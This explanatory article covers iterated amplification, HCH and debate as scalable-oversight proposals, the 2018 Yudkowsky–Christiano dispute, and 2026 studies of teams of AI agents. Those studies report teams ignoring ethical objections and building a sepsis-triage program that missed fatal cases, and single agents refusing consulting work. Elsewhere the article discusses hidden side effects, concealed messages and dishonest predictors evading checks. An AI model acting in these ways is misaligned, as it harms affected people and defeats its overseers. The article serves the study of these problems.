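# Criticism of iterated amplification and AI safety via debate, and how the research program changed

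## Amplification, HCH and debate as first proposed

Iterated amplification and AI safety via debate are proposals for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check unaided. Both are approaches to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI model, and a new model then learns to imitate the person and the helpers together. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who decides which one wins.

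Paul Christiano worked out amplification in a series of online posts. In January 2016 he defined HCH, an idealized version of amplification. That year he also published a training scheme he called ALBA, and in October he posted an account of the amplification step alone. By 2018 he was at OpenAI, where he co-wrote two papers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the debate game that May in *AI safety via debate*. They had come upon it while trying to understand amplification better. In October, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first experiments on amplification.

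### When a person cannot judge the work

A model learns from a training signal, meaning labels, demonstrations or scores that indicate how well it is doing. For some tasks, a program can compute the signal, such as the score in a game of Go. For others, a person supplies it by doing the task or judging the result. People can judge more tasks than they can do. For example, someone who can't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still see whether the robot has done one.

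Some tasks are too complex for one person to do, or even to understand well enough to grade someone else's attempt. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting for results is too slow. For example, a city that wanted to learn from the long-term health of its transit systems would wait about ten years for each new data point.

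A developer could still train on approval, rewarding whatever looks good to the person. But approval then differs from quality, and training favors behavior that wins approval without being good. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with real benefit. A system that maximizes it, however, may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. An overseer could instead refuse to approve anything they do not understand. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano illustrated the drawback with an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up a large space of things the system could do. Lang and Forré (2025) still start from this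 problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, observing that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable.

### The amplification loop

Amplification relies on the fact that a person with assistants can do more than the same person alone. The loop starts with a human H and a simple model A[0]. In the amplification step, H works on a question with many copies of the current model, and the whole team goes by the name Amplify(H, A[n]). The team is slow and expensive, but its answers are better than the model's own. In the distillation step, a single faster model learns to reproduce the team's answers. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critic's post, states the recursion in one line, here with the spelling adjusted:

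A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

One of Christiano's early examples shows a single round, in which H is asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A[0], asked directly, replies that it does not know. H therefore asks a copy of A[0] how to measure solubility and learns that it is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H then asks how much of each dissolves in a liter, gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble, which no single copy could have worked out. Distillation then trains A[1] on this question and answer, along with many others, until A[1] can answer such questions directly. In the next round, H can use a solubility question as a single step in answering a harder one.

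The team does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argued that if ten copies working together do ten percent better than one copy, their answers are still worth learning from. The method most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves, a search procedure runs the network many times to find a better move, and the network then trains to predict the move the search chose. Unlike Go, whose rules determine who won, amplification has no outside score, so a good answer is defined only by how H splits questions and combines the results. To compare two transit designs, H might ask about usefulness, cost and risk, and would then have to decide how much each matters. The hope was that the model would learn those value judgments along with the skill.

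The argument for safety is inductive. H is trustworthy by assumption, and A[0] imitates H closely enough to be trustworthy too. Suppose that a trustworthy person working with trustworthy helpers makes a trustworthy team, and that distillation copies the team without introducing new aims. Then A[1] is trustworthy, and the same reasoning applies to A[2] and later models. The disputes of 2018 were largely about these two assumptions. At each round the overseer is a little stronger than the model it trains, so nobody has to judge work far above their own level. The argument also assumes that people think generally enough to work through any problem, given enough time and helpers.

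### HCH, the limit of the loop

The team that the model imitates grows exponentially with each round. If A[0] is useless and H consults two copies of the model on each question, A[1] imitates one person working alone, A[2] imitates a team of three, and A[3] imitates a team of seven. In general, A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is more than a million after twenty rounds.

HCH is an idealized version of this tree, infinitely deep and free of copying errors. A person answers a question with access to a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH can't be built, but Christiano offered it as the best precise definition he had of a person's considered judgment, while acknowledging that it had many problems.

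HCH is useful because one can ask what it could do before asking whether any training process would come close to it. If HCH cannot do a task, perfect training would not help. In October 2016, Christiano himself posed a hard case, in which each copy of H works for one day, H has never encountered calculus, and the tree is asked for a good textbook on general relativity. No copy can learn the theory in a day, so the tree as a whole would have to hold an understanding that no person in it has. Those people would still have to write individual sentences that get the physics right. Christiano thought this sounded hard and did not claim to know how to do it.

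### Competitiveness and informed oversight

Christiano wanted a safe method to be competitive too, meaning that it should cost little more and perform little worse than the unsafe method it replaces. Otherwise, commercial or military rivals would have a reason to use the unsafe method. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, later split this requirement into training competitiveness (the cost of producing the system) and performance competitiveness (how well the finished system works). Amplification looked better on running costs than on training costs, because the tree of helpers exists only during training. The result is an ordinary neural network that costs about as much to run as any other, but the cost of training it was an open question.

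The induction also assumes that the overseer can see enough of the model's reasoning to judge its output. A model trained to copy its overseer's answers needs less inspection than one trained on its overseer's scores, because a score is only as reliable as the overseer's understanding of what the model did. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use scores. Informed oversight means giving the overseer enough insight into the model's reasoning to notice harmful effects hidden in its output.

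Being smarter than the model does not guarantee this. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a model that must fill in part of a Sudoku grid in a way that fits some complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle, but most of its solutions will not match the model's entries, so it cannot tell whether those entries are any good. This is easy to fix by rewarding the model for showing its full solution. In another example, the model must produce pictures of cats that carry no hidden message. An overseer who cannot detect such messages has to give every cat picture the same score. Although the model could prove that a picture contains a message by pointing it out, there is no short proof that a picture contains none. Letting the overseer read the model's thought process would help, provided that the overseer understands how the model works inside.

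### The debate game

Debate gives the model an opponent with a reason to point out what is wrong. The rules are short:

1. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. The agents take turns making brief statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who said the most true and useful things. One agent's win is the other's loss.

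Once training is over, the system can simply give its opening answer and skip the argument.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the debate game with a choice of vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. An agent that switches answers midway admits defeat. The judge never sees a full list of beaches, prices and temperatures. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. Since each agent picks the reply most damaging to the other, an answer that survives this path gives the judge some reason to think it would survive the others. This reasoning depends on what they called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They thought experiments were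 needed to find out whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

To work out which questions debate could settle in principle, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P, which are those a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If one agent may supply evidence x for the judge to check, H can settle the questions in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are fast to verify. The answer to a question q is then yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x makes the judge accept. If an opponent may reply with any y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice wins only if she has a statement x that holds up against every reply.

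Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of all questions that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof uses a standard result that any PSPACE problem can be turned into an alternating formula of this kind. Two perfect players then determine whether the formula is true, one choosing the "there exists" moves and the other the "for all" moves.

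A debate about how many primes lie below 100 shows the mechanism. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, when there are actually 25. She must also say how many lie below 50. If she gives the true figure, 15, she is committed to 11 between 50 and 100. There are only 10, so Bob points to that half. She splits it again, Bob again points to the part with the false count, and after about seven halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality. A range of n-bit numbers holds 2ⁿ candidates, but the debate needs only about n rounds.

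The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, which did not hold when people later debated hard questions at OpenAI. Bob, for example, has to know which half contains the false count, not just that the total is wrong. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Their point was that a weak judge need not, in theory, limit what the debaters can learn.

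Like debate, amplification reaches PSPACE, since that class also describes recursion to polynomial depth. In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no stake in the larger question answers each sub-question, whereas in debate an agent defending a position answers it. Irving and colleagues argued that debate has the advantage when the useful sub-question is too hard for a person to think of, because the opponent will find it.

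"AI safety via debate" lists ten reasons to worry about its proposal. Judges might keep believing whatever they already believed, and debate might then fail to correct a false opening statement that matched their prejudices. Playing the debate game might take more model capacity than knowing the answer, which would make systems trained this way less competitive. The theory also describes perfect play, which no trained system achieves. The paper expresses the hope that nearly perfect players would be nearly honest, but calls this "far from a solid argument".

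### The first experiments

Language models in 2018 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% of the time with four. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

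The honest player won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten as before, although the liar could use the best of nine possible lies. In a stricter version, the liar could change its claim during the game and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit out of ten. The honest player then won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still above the judge's unaided accuracy but by much less. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, so the test came close to the theory's assumption of perfect play. *AI safety via debate* also describes a website on which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. The honest side usually won in informal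 play.

The amplification experiments also had no human participants. Christiano and colleagues chose five algorithmic puzzles and replaced H with a fixed rule that split each question into easier ones. A second model learned to imitate the rule, which kept the number of calls to the rule low.

| Task | Question | How the rule splits it | Calls to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then half again, plus one if k is odd | 7,000 |
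| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Find the two values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all matching bit strings? | Put 0, then 1, for the first wildcard and add | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to this item's tree? | Find an item nearer the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
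| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

The model was never shown correct answers to hard questions. It was trained on answers that the rule built from the model's own earlier answers, yet it learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed thousands of calls to the rule but about twice as much computation per question. The results were encouraging for competitiveness, at least on tasks with good decompositions. The researchers had chosen such tasks, and said that the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), explained that using a real person instead of the rule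 would have introduced complications, and that the company planned to do so later.

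## The 2018 dispute over whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

The safety argument for amplification assumes that a trustworthy person working with trustworthy helpers makes a trustworthy team. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote up his objections to amplification in March 2018 and published them later that spring as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), with Christiano's replies inserted in the text. Several objections concerned the difficulty of imitating people and the resources it would take, but the first was about this assumption.

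Yudkowsky's general complaint was that Christiano's answers did not combine into one workable design, because an answer that eased one difficulty seemed to make another worse. Christiano replied that the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. But he was much more hopeful about solving them, and thought rival approaches to AI safety would face most of them too.

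### The composition argument

Yudkowsky began by arguing that a system made of aligned parts can still behave in an unaligned way, a point he expected Christiano to accept. An agent is aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what the people it works for want. But an agent that wants to avoid harm can refuse to take part in a harmful plan only if it can see that the plan is harmful. In a large tree of helpers, each person sees one small question, while the tree as a whole may work out something that none of them understands. Their good intentions then cannot guide what the tree does with that knowledge.

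Yudkowsky compared the tree to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces replies that read like a fluent speaker's. Searle argued that the room does not understand Chinese, since the person inside doesn't. Yudkowsky thought the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. The person also couldn't use the room to order food they like, because they don't know what the characters mean. If the whole can differ from its parts in what it understands, it might also differ in whether it is aligned.

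The comparison came out of conversations between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano describing people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, none of whom understand the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not unfair.

A second version of the argument replaces the room with a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. Many good people operate its parts by hand, and they may write a different symbol whenever they think it is right. They still cannot steer the machine toward good ends, because they don't know what the symbols are doing.

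### One-day workers and Hessian-free optimization

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a system like Christiano's could not do. Yudkowsky responded by asking how a group of workers could invent Hessian-free optimization if each ran for at most one day. The workers in his example are bright, but they start out knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening.

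Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, and it helps to know how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change. The Hessian is the full table of those changes, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. The method uses this information without writing out the table. Yudkowsky admitted that it was already out of date, but he picked it because it has no everyday metaphor. People can get some feeling for a second derivative by thinking about acceleration, but he saw no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. Even if there were one, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

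Christiano's own 2016 example of the general relativity textbook raises the same doubt about what the tree can do. Yudkowsky added a doubt about safety. He could see the workers succeeding only by carrying out the steps of a powerful AI program that they did not understand. The program would then determine what the group did, even if the workers meant well.

Yudkowsky also questioned the analogy with AlphaGo Zero, because Go has an external score that keeps the program aimed at winning throughout training. He imagined a different Go network, which finds somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, then runs it further and repeats the process. If the original network stops improving at some point, so does the whole series, because there is no external score to distinguish better moves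 from worse ones. On this view, amplification can get no further than the person at its center would get by thinking indefinitely. Christiano agreed, but did not regard this as a strong objection. He thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had only a short time.

Yudkowsky partly agreed. He believed that a tree amounting to a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, although a civilization can go wrong in its own ways. But as he understood the training scheme, the first agents would be less able than an average person, and each simulated person could work for only a day because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

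### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He wrote that a system becomes unaligned because specific optimization pressures within it cause trouble. Optimization here means searching for whatever does best by some measure, and it is harmful when the measure differs from what people want. Christiano aimed to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and then repeat the process with the resulting stronger agents.

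Yudkowsky had already described one way this could fail. The tree might run a search for whatever its members approve of most strongly. If the search became much smarter than the members, he expected it to find ways to manipulate them into approving. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that amplification would then face the original alignment problem again. The method works only if there is some way to gain capability without such optimization. He thought they disagreed about whether people can break thinking into small pieces, and he proposed finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiments. In the comments below the post, he predicted good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader followed up two years later, he acknowledged that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

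### The missing premise

The people operating the Turing machine are a counterexample to the general rule that aligned parts make an aligned whole, and one counterexample is enough to refute the rule. The example does not show that every arrangement of aligned agents fails, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did. He asked for a narrower assumption that was true and could support the scheme, and wrote that he did not know which one Christiano wanted to use.

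"No harmful optimization at any step" is such an assumption, and it deals with the counterexample. People who run an unaligned AI program by hand have combined their efforts in a way that adds harmful optimization, so the assumption rules their arrangement out. However, Christiano did not define harmful optimization precisely enough for anyone to check whether a given way of splitting up a question introduces it. One commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure toward misalignment. He answered that removing it was his goal, and listed three sources of pressure that he was still struggling with:

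- People may optimize deliberately in order to stay competitive, and may be unable to align the result.
- Ideas may spread through the tree because they are good at spreading, whether or not they are true or useful.
- The people in the tree may sometimes, at random or in unusual situations, start to pursue harmful ends themselves.

In another exchange in the comments, closer to the central disagreement, a commenter doubted that a tree could solve a problem such as how to upload a human brain to a computer. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, each working for a week in turn, could match one scientist working for a year. The commenter thought they probably could, since a newcomer could spend a day or two absorbing what the others had found and then add to it. But with ten minutes each, the commenter argued, nobody would have time to absorb anything. The knowledge would exist only in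 the pattern of messages, and the scientists would become "human transistors" running a program that none of them could vouch for.

Christiano replied that people can divide knowledge as well as work. If a theory consists of two constraints, one person can track the first and another the second, while others reason about whatever satisfies both. He claimed that this works for anything people can write down formally, including calculus, and that intuition mainly speeds up the reasoning. But he recognized that this brings back the safety problem, because people who handle a theory only in pieces may fail to notice that it contains an optimizer with its own aims. He answered that the tree could also break down the job of inspecting the theory. He expected the inspection to require only easier searches than the one that produced the theory, so that the checking would not go on forever.

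The scheme therefore depends on decomposition both to solve the problem and to check that the solution is not doing something harmful. Christiano gave reasons to hope that both were possible but offered no proof or experiment for either. Another commenter objected that he had only moved the alignment problem from the agents to the strategy for combining them, where it looked just as hard. This is a fair account of where the difficulty went, but the move could still be worthwhile because people can read a strategy written out as questions and answers more easily than the inside of a neural network. That advantage disappears if the questions become so small that people learn nothing about the overall plan from reading them.

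### The same disagreement in 2022

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a list of 43 points about why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone, and in several of them he restated the link between understanding and control. He argued that a plan powerful enough to matter would rely on facts that people do not know, so they could not work out its effects by reading it. He compared this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century, who would not understand why cold air comes out. He also expected sufficiently intelligent AI systems to be able to coordinate and act as a single agent. This matters for debate as well as amplification, because debate relies on each system having a reason to expose the other.

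Christiano responded later that year with a list of agreements and disagreements. He expected early powerful systems to learn from smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that would at first involve many people. He also thought Yudkowsky put too much weight on getting everything right at the first critical attempt and too little on what researchers could learn from earlier, less dangerous attempts. Christiano therefore still relied on composition, and the two still disagreed about whether people could understand what the combined system was doing.

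### Composition in teams of AI agents

One reader of the 2018 exchange remarked that ordinary bureaucracies are only moderately unaligned because executives keep a rough overview of the whole organization. By 2026, researchers could study whether aligned parts make an aligned whole by giving the same task to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on ten consulting assignments and two software projects, all of which set a business goal against an ethical one. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. This was partly because single agents more often refused the consulting work, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But excluding refusals only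 reduced single agents' lead on ethics from 2.92 points to 2.27 on a seven-point scale. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found those from teams less ethical.

The transcripts fit Yudkowsky's description quite well. A manager split up the task, and concerns it left out of a subtask's instructions tended to disappear. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics. Agents with broader roles raised objections, but their colleagues ignored the objections and then stopped emailing the agents who had raised them. Shen and colleagues concluded that "alignment does not compose by default". The effect depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished on the consulting and hospital tasks but stayed the same on a news recommendation task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, although one scored poorly on ethics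 even when working alone and the other had trouble following the team's procedures.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) looked for the cause. A manager agent divided a software project among eight coding agents that could not message one another. One project was a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

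The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a news recommendation project, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. More capable models therefore did not consistently make teams safer or less safe.

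Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. The table shows each arrangement's safety gain over the ordinary team, averaged across models, before and after adjusting statistically for those three behaviors. If the behaviors explain a gain, the adjustment should shrink it toward zero.

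| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught | Gain after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with one coder as safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 points | 12 points |

The group chat's gain was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The safety lead, who could change any file, restored much of the testing and fixing that a single agent would have done. The written specification apparently worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

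The adjustment alone does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, since runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out, though it had to quote evidence for every behavior it recorded. The effect of having a safety lead is better evidence, because the researchers assigned that responsibility themselves and both behavior and results improved. On the news project, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. All of the agents were Claude models.

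*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different user, with a single coordinator serving everyone. Its 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. The teams did worse in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams also left more of the work undone. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

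The clinic scenarios help show whether teams failed because they lacked information or because they didn't use it. Agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine appointments, and in half of the scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. Yet for 80% of the patients that the teams failed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. For Sonnet 5 teams the figure was 47%, so missing information mattered more. Three added instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients alternatives instead of a same-day visit, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Dividing the work did not make these failures inevitable, but the fixes that Paliskara and colleagues found were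 specific to each setting.

All of these teams differ from an HCH tree. In HCH, whoever asks a sub-question also uses the answer, so someone is responsible for every answer at every level. In the ordinary software teams, nobody had explicit responsibility for the safety of the finished program. Those teams had nine agents in two layers, whereas HCH is infinitely deep and can devote whole branches to checking. The agents in *Worse Together* served users with competing wishes, while everyone in an HCH tree works for the person who asked the original question. None of the studies trained a new model on a team's output, as amplification would.

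The studies also used problems that a single agent could understand. Any of the coding agents could have grasped that missing a sepsis case kills a patient, and a single agent running on the same model usually built a safer program. The results therefore support Yudkowsky's general point, but in an easier setting than his. They also show that a team can go wrong without any hidden optimizer. Christiano could answer that the cost target in the instructions was still a specific pressure, but such pressures are common in ordinary work. The most reliable remedy on the software projects combined a written specification with one agent who had authority over the whole program. None of Yudkowsky's one-day workers could fill that role, because someone who learned algebra that morning cannot judge whether a design that uses Hessian-free optimization is safe.

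## The 2018 dispute over imitation, hidden side effects and cost

Yudkowsky saw one large advantage in amplification. A model that copies people might avoid most of the dangers he expected from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Much of *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* is about whether an imperfect copy would still have that advantage, and what preserving it would require.

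### The X-and-only-X problem

A developer can test for some property X and train a system to have it, but the test cannot confirm that the output is optimized for X and nothing else, which is what the developer wants. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can run the program on scrambled cubes and reward short solutions, but the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to emit cellphone signals. It would score just as well, and nobody looking at the solutions would notice. The cat pictures with hidden messages pose the same problem.

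The problem also gives careless developers a head start. A team that wants X and doesn't care what else comes with it can use the test as its training signal and begin at once, while a team that wants X and nothing else has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this general kind could easily add two years to a safety-minded project.

Christiano described the cause slightly differently. He wrote that training selects only for X but can produce a system that pursues another goal, Y, and that the system's actions then serve both X and Y. He accepted that the problem was real.

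Exact imitation would avoid hidden side effects. If a trustworthy person would write a cube program without a hidden transmitter, an exact copy of that person would do the same, and nobody would need a test for transmitters. This idea was the part of Christiano's thinking that most interested Yudkowsky.

### The imitation dilemma

Copying someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky gave the example of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master. A program can beat Shusaku by playing in any style that wins, but it has to play as he would to fool a scholar. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

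An AI that copied a person perfectly would have to be able to learn something equivalent to an entire human brain, and Yudkowsky concluded that it would be a superintelligence. Developers could probably build other dangerous systems well before this one. They also couldn't use amplification to make the imitator safe, because amplification can't start without it. Later rounds require even more capability, because the model then has to copy whole teams.

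If a developer settles for a looser copy, the safety guarantee depends on how the copy differs from the original. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller, provided this was known to be the only difference. He expected a copy whose outputs were merely close to Christiano's by some numerical measure to lose the guarantee quickly, because a clever system could do harm through small changes. A copy that only passes for human in conversation offers no protection against anything people can't detect, such as the transmitter.

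Christiano conceded almost all of this. He replied that perfect imitation would solve X-and-only-X, but that he didn't find it plausible and his approach did not rely on it. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Christiano's blog, explains why with the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the rest. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. The developer wants it to stack them slowly and successfully, which the person never demonstrates. Knocking the pile over every time would match the person in 5% of trials, so failing on purpose is the better imitation.

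In the essay, Christiano suggests fixing this by going back to maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behavior. But such a score is a test for X, so this fix brings back the problem that imitation was supposed to avoid.

### Informed oversight and worst-case training

Christiano therefore proposed two other ways to deal with hidden side effects. One was informed oversight, which was meant to help the overseer notice these effects. The model might share its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, with a second model that explains its actions. The overseer of the cube program would need to learn from the explanation that some of the code was there to send signals.

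The other was training for the worst case. A model can behave well in every situation that the overseer checks and still fail disastrously in a new one. In February 2018, Christiano had described three ways to look for such failures:

- **Adversarial training:** A second system searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and developers train the model on whatever it finds. The search can miss things. If each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, the outside world will eventually turn up failures that the search never reached.
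- **Verification:** Developers try to prove that no input leads to a catastrophe. They first need a precise definition of a catastrophe, and Christiano had no satisfactory way to get one.
- **Transparency:** Developers look inside the model to see why it behaves well. They might discover, for instance, that it cooperates only because it expects punishment otherwise.

With these methods in place, a poor imitation would make many mistakes but would not pursue harmful ends. Lower intelligence would make it less useful but no less safe. One commenter tested this idea by imagining people who work as assistants to aliens and try hard to avoid disasters. The commenter had doubted that people could learn enough about alien life to avoid them, but came to think they might, because there are few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognize.

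The reply mostly deferred the problem. Both methods were still research goals in 2018, and Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would consider himself largely doomed if either turned out to be impossible. Both methods also need an overseer smarter than the model. Amplification was supposed to supply that overseer, so the reply depends on the same disputed claim that people can safely break thinking into pieces.

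The comments also revealed a disagreement about how hard worst-case training would be. Yudkowsky had argued elsewhere that natural selection optimized humans for spreading their genes, yet humans didn't adopt that as their explicit goal, and that AI training might miss its target in the same way. Christiano answered that evolution involved no attempt to prevent this, whereas developers can deliberately create situations in which the intended goal and its rivals call for different actions, or in which the AI appears to be unmonitored. He also thought that training an AI to accept correction was more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about a complicated goal. These are reasons to think the analogy exaggerates the difficulty, but they don't show that the available techniques are good enough.

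### How many samples it takes to catch a dishonest predictor

In earlier conversations, Christiano had suggested a way to get faithful imitation from untrusted AI systems. As Yudkowsky recalled it, developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one would simply try to predict people accurately. Where the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real person and drop the predictors that predicted badly. Yudkowsky tried to work out how many times they would have to ask.

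He imagined a tree of helpers that exchange a quadrillion messages, and supposed that an attacker could corrupt the result by replacing a billion of them, or one in a million. A dishonest predictor therefore needs to shift only a millionth of its probability from honest messages to bad ones, and its predictions otherwise match an honest predictor's.

Say that the honest predictor gives probability p to the message that the person actually sends. The dishonest one gives it p(1 − ε), where ε is one millionth. Each honest sample multiplies the odds in favor of the dishonest predictor by 1 − ε, and after n samples the odds have changed by a factor of

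(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn)

A million samples thus reduce the odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Seven million reduce them by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, which makes the odds slightly better than 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor. Each sample is a day of someone's thinking, so seven million samples would take about 19,000 years of work.

Yudkowsky then doubled the figure to 14 million samples. Among a million predictors, some could make risky bets about what people will say, and about a thousand of them would gain a 1,000 to 1 advantage by luck. Overcoming that advantage would take another seven million samples. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that developers might need all 14 million for each bad predictor they wanted to remove. His procedure also compared the predictors' probabilities for every possible message, and no real computer could list all those messages.

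Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, O(1) samples per bad predictor would be enough, meaning a fixed number that does not grow as the dishonest shift gets smaller. He gave no method, and described this as a tricky math problem that worried him less than the others. Yudkowsky added a note that he might have found a more efficient procedure, using a second network that learns to tell imitations from the real thing. The calculation therefore applies to one simple procedure, and does not prove that every procedure must be as inefficient.

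Dishonesty is easier to catch when it is concentrated in one message. If a predictor behaves honestly until a crucial message and then assigns all its probability to a bad one, its prediction at that point differs completely from the honest predictor's. Checking with the person being imitated before sending the message would then expose the dishonesty with a single sample.

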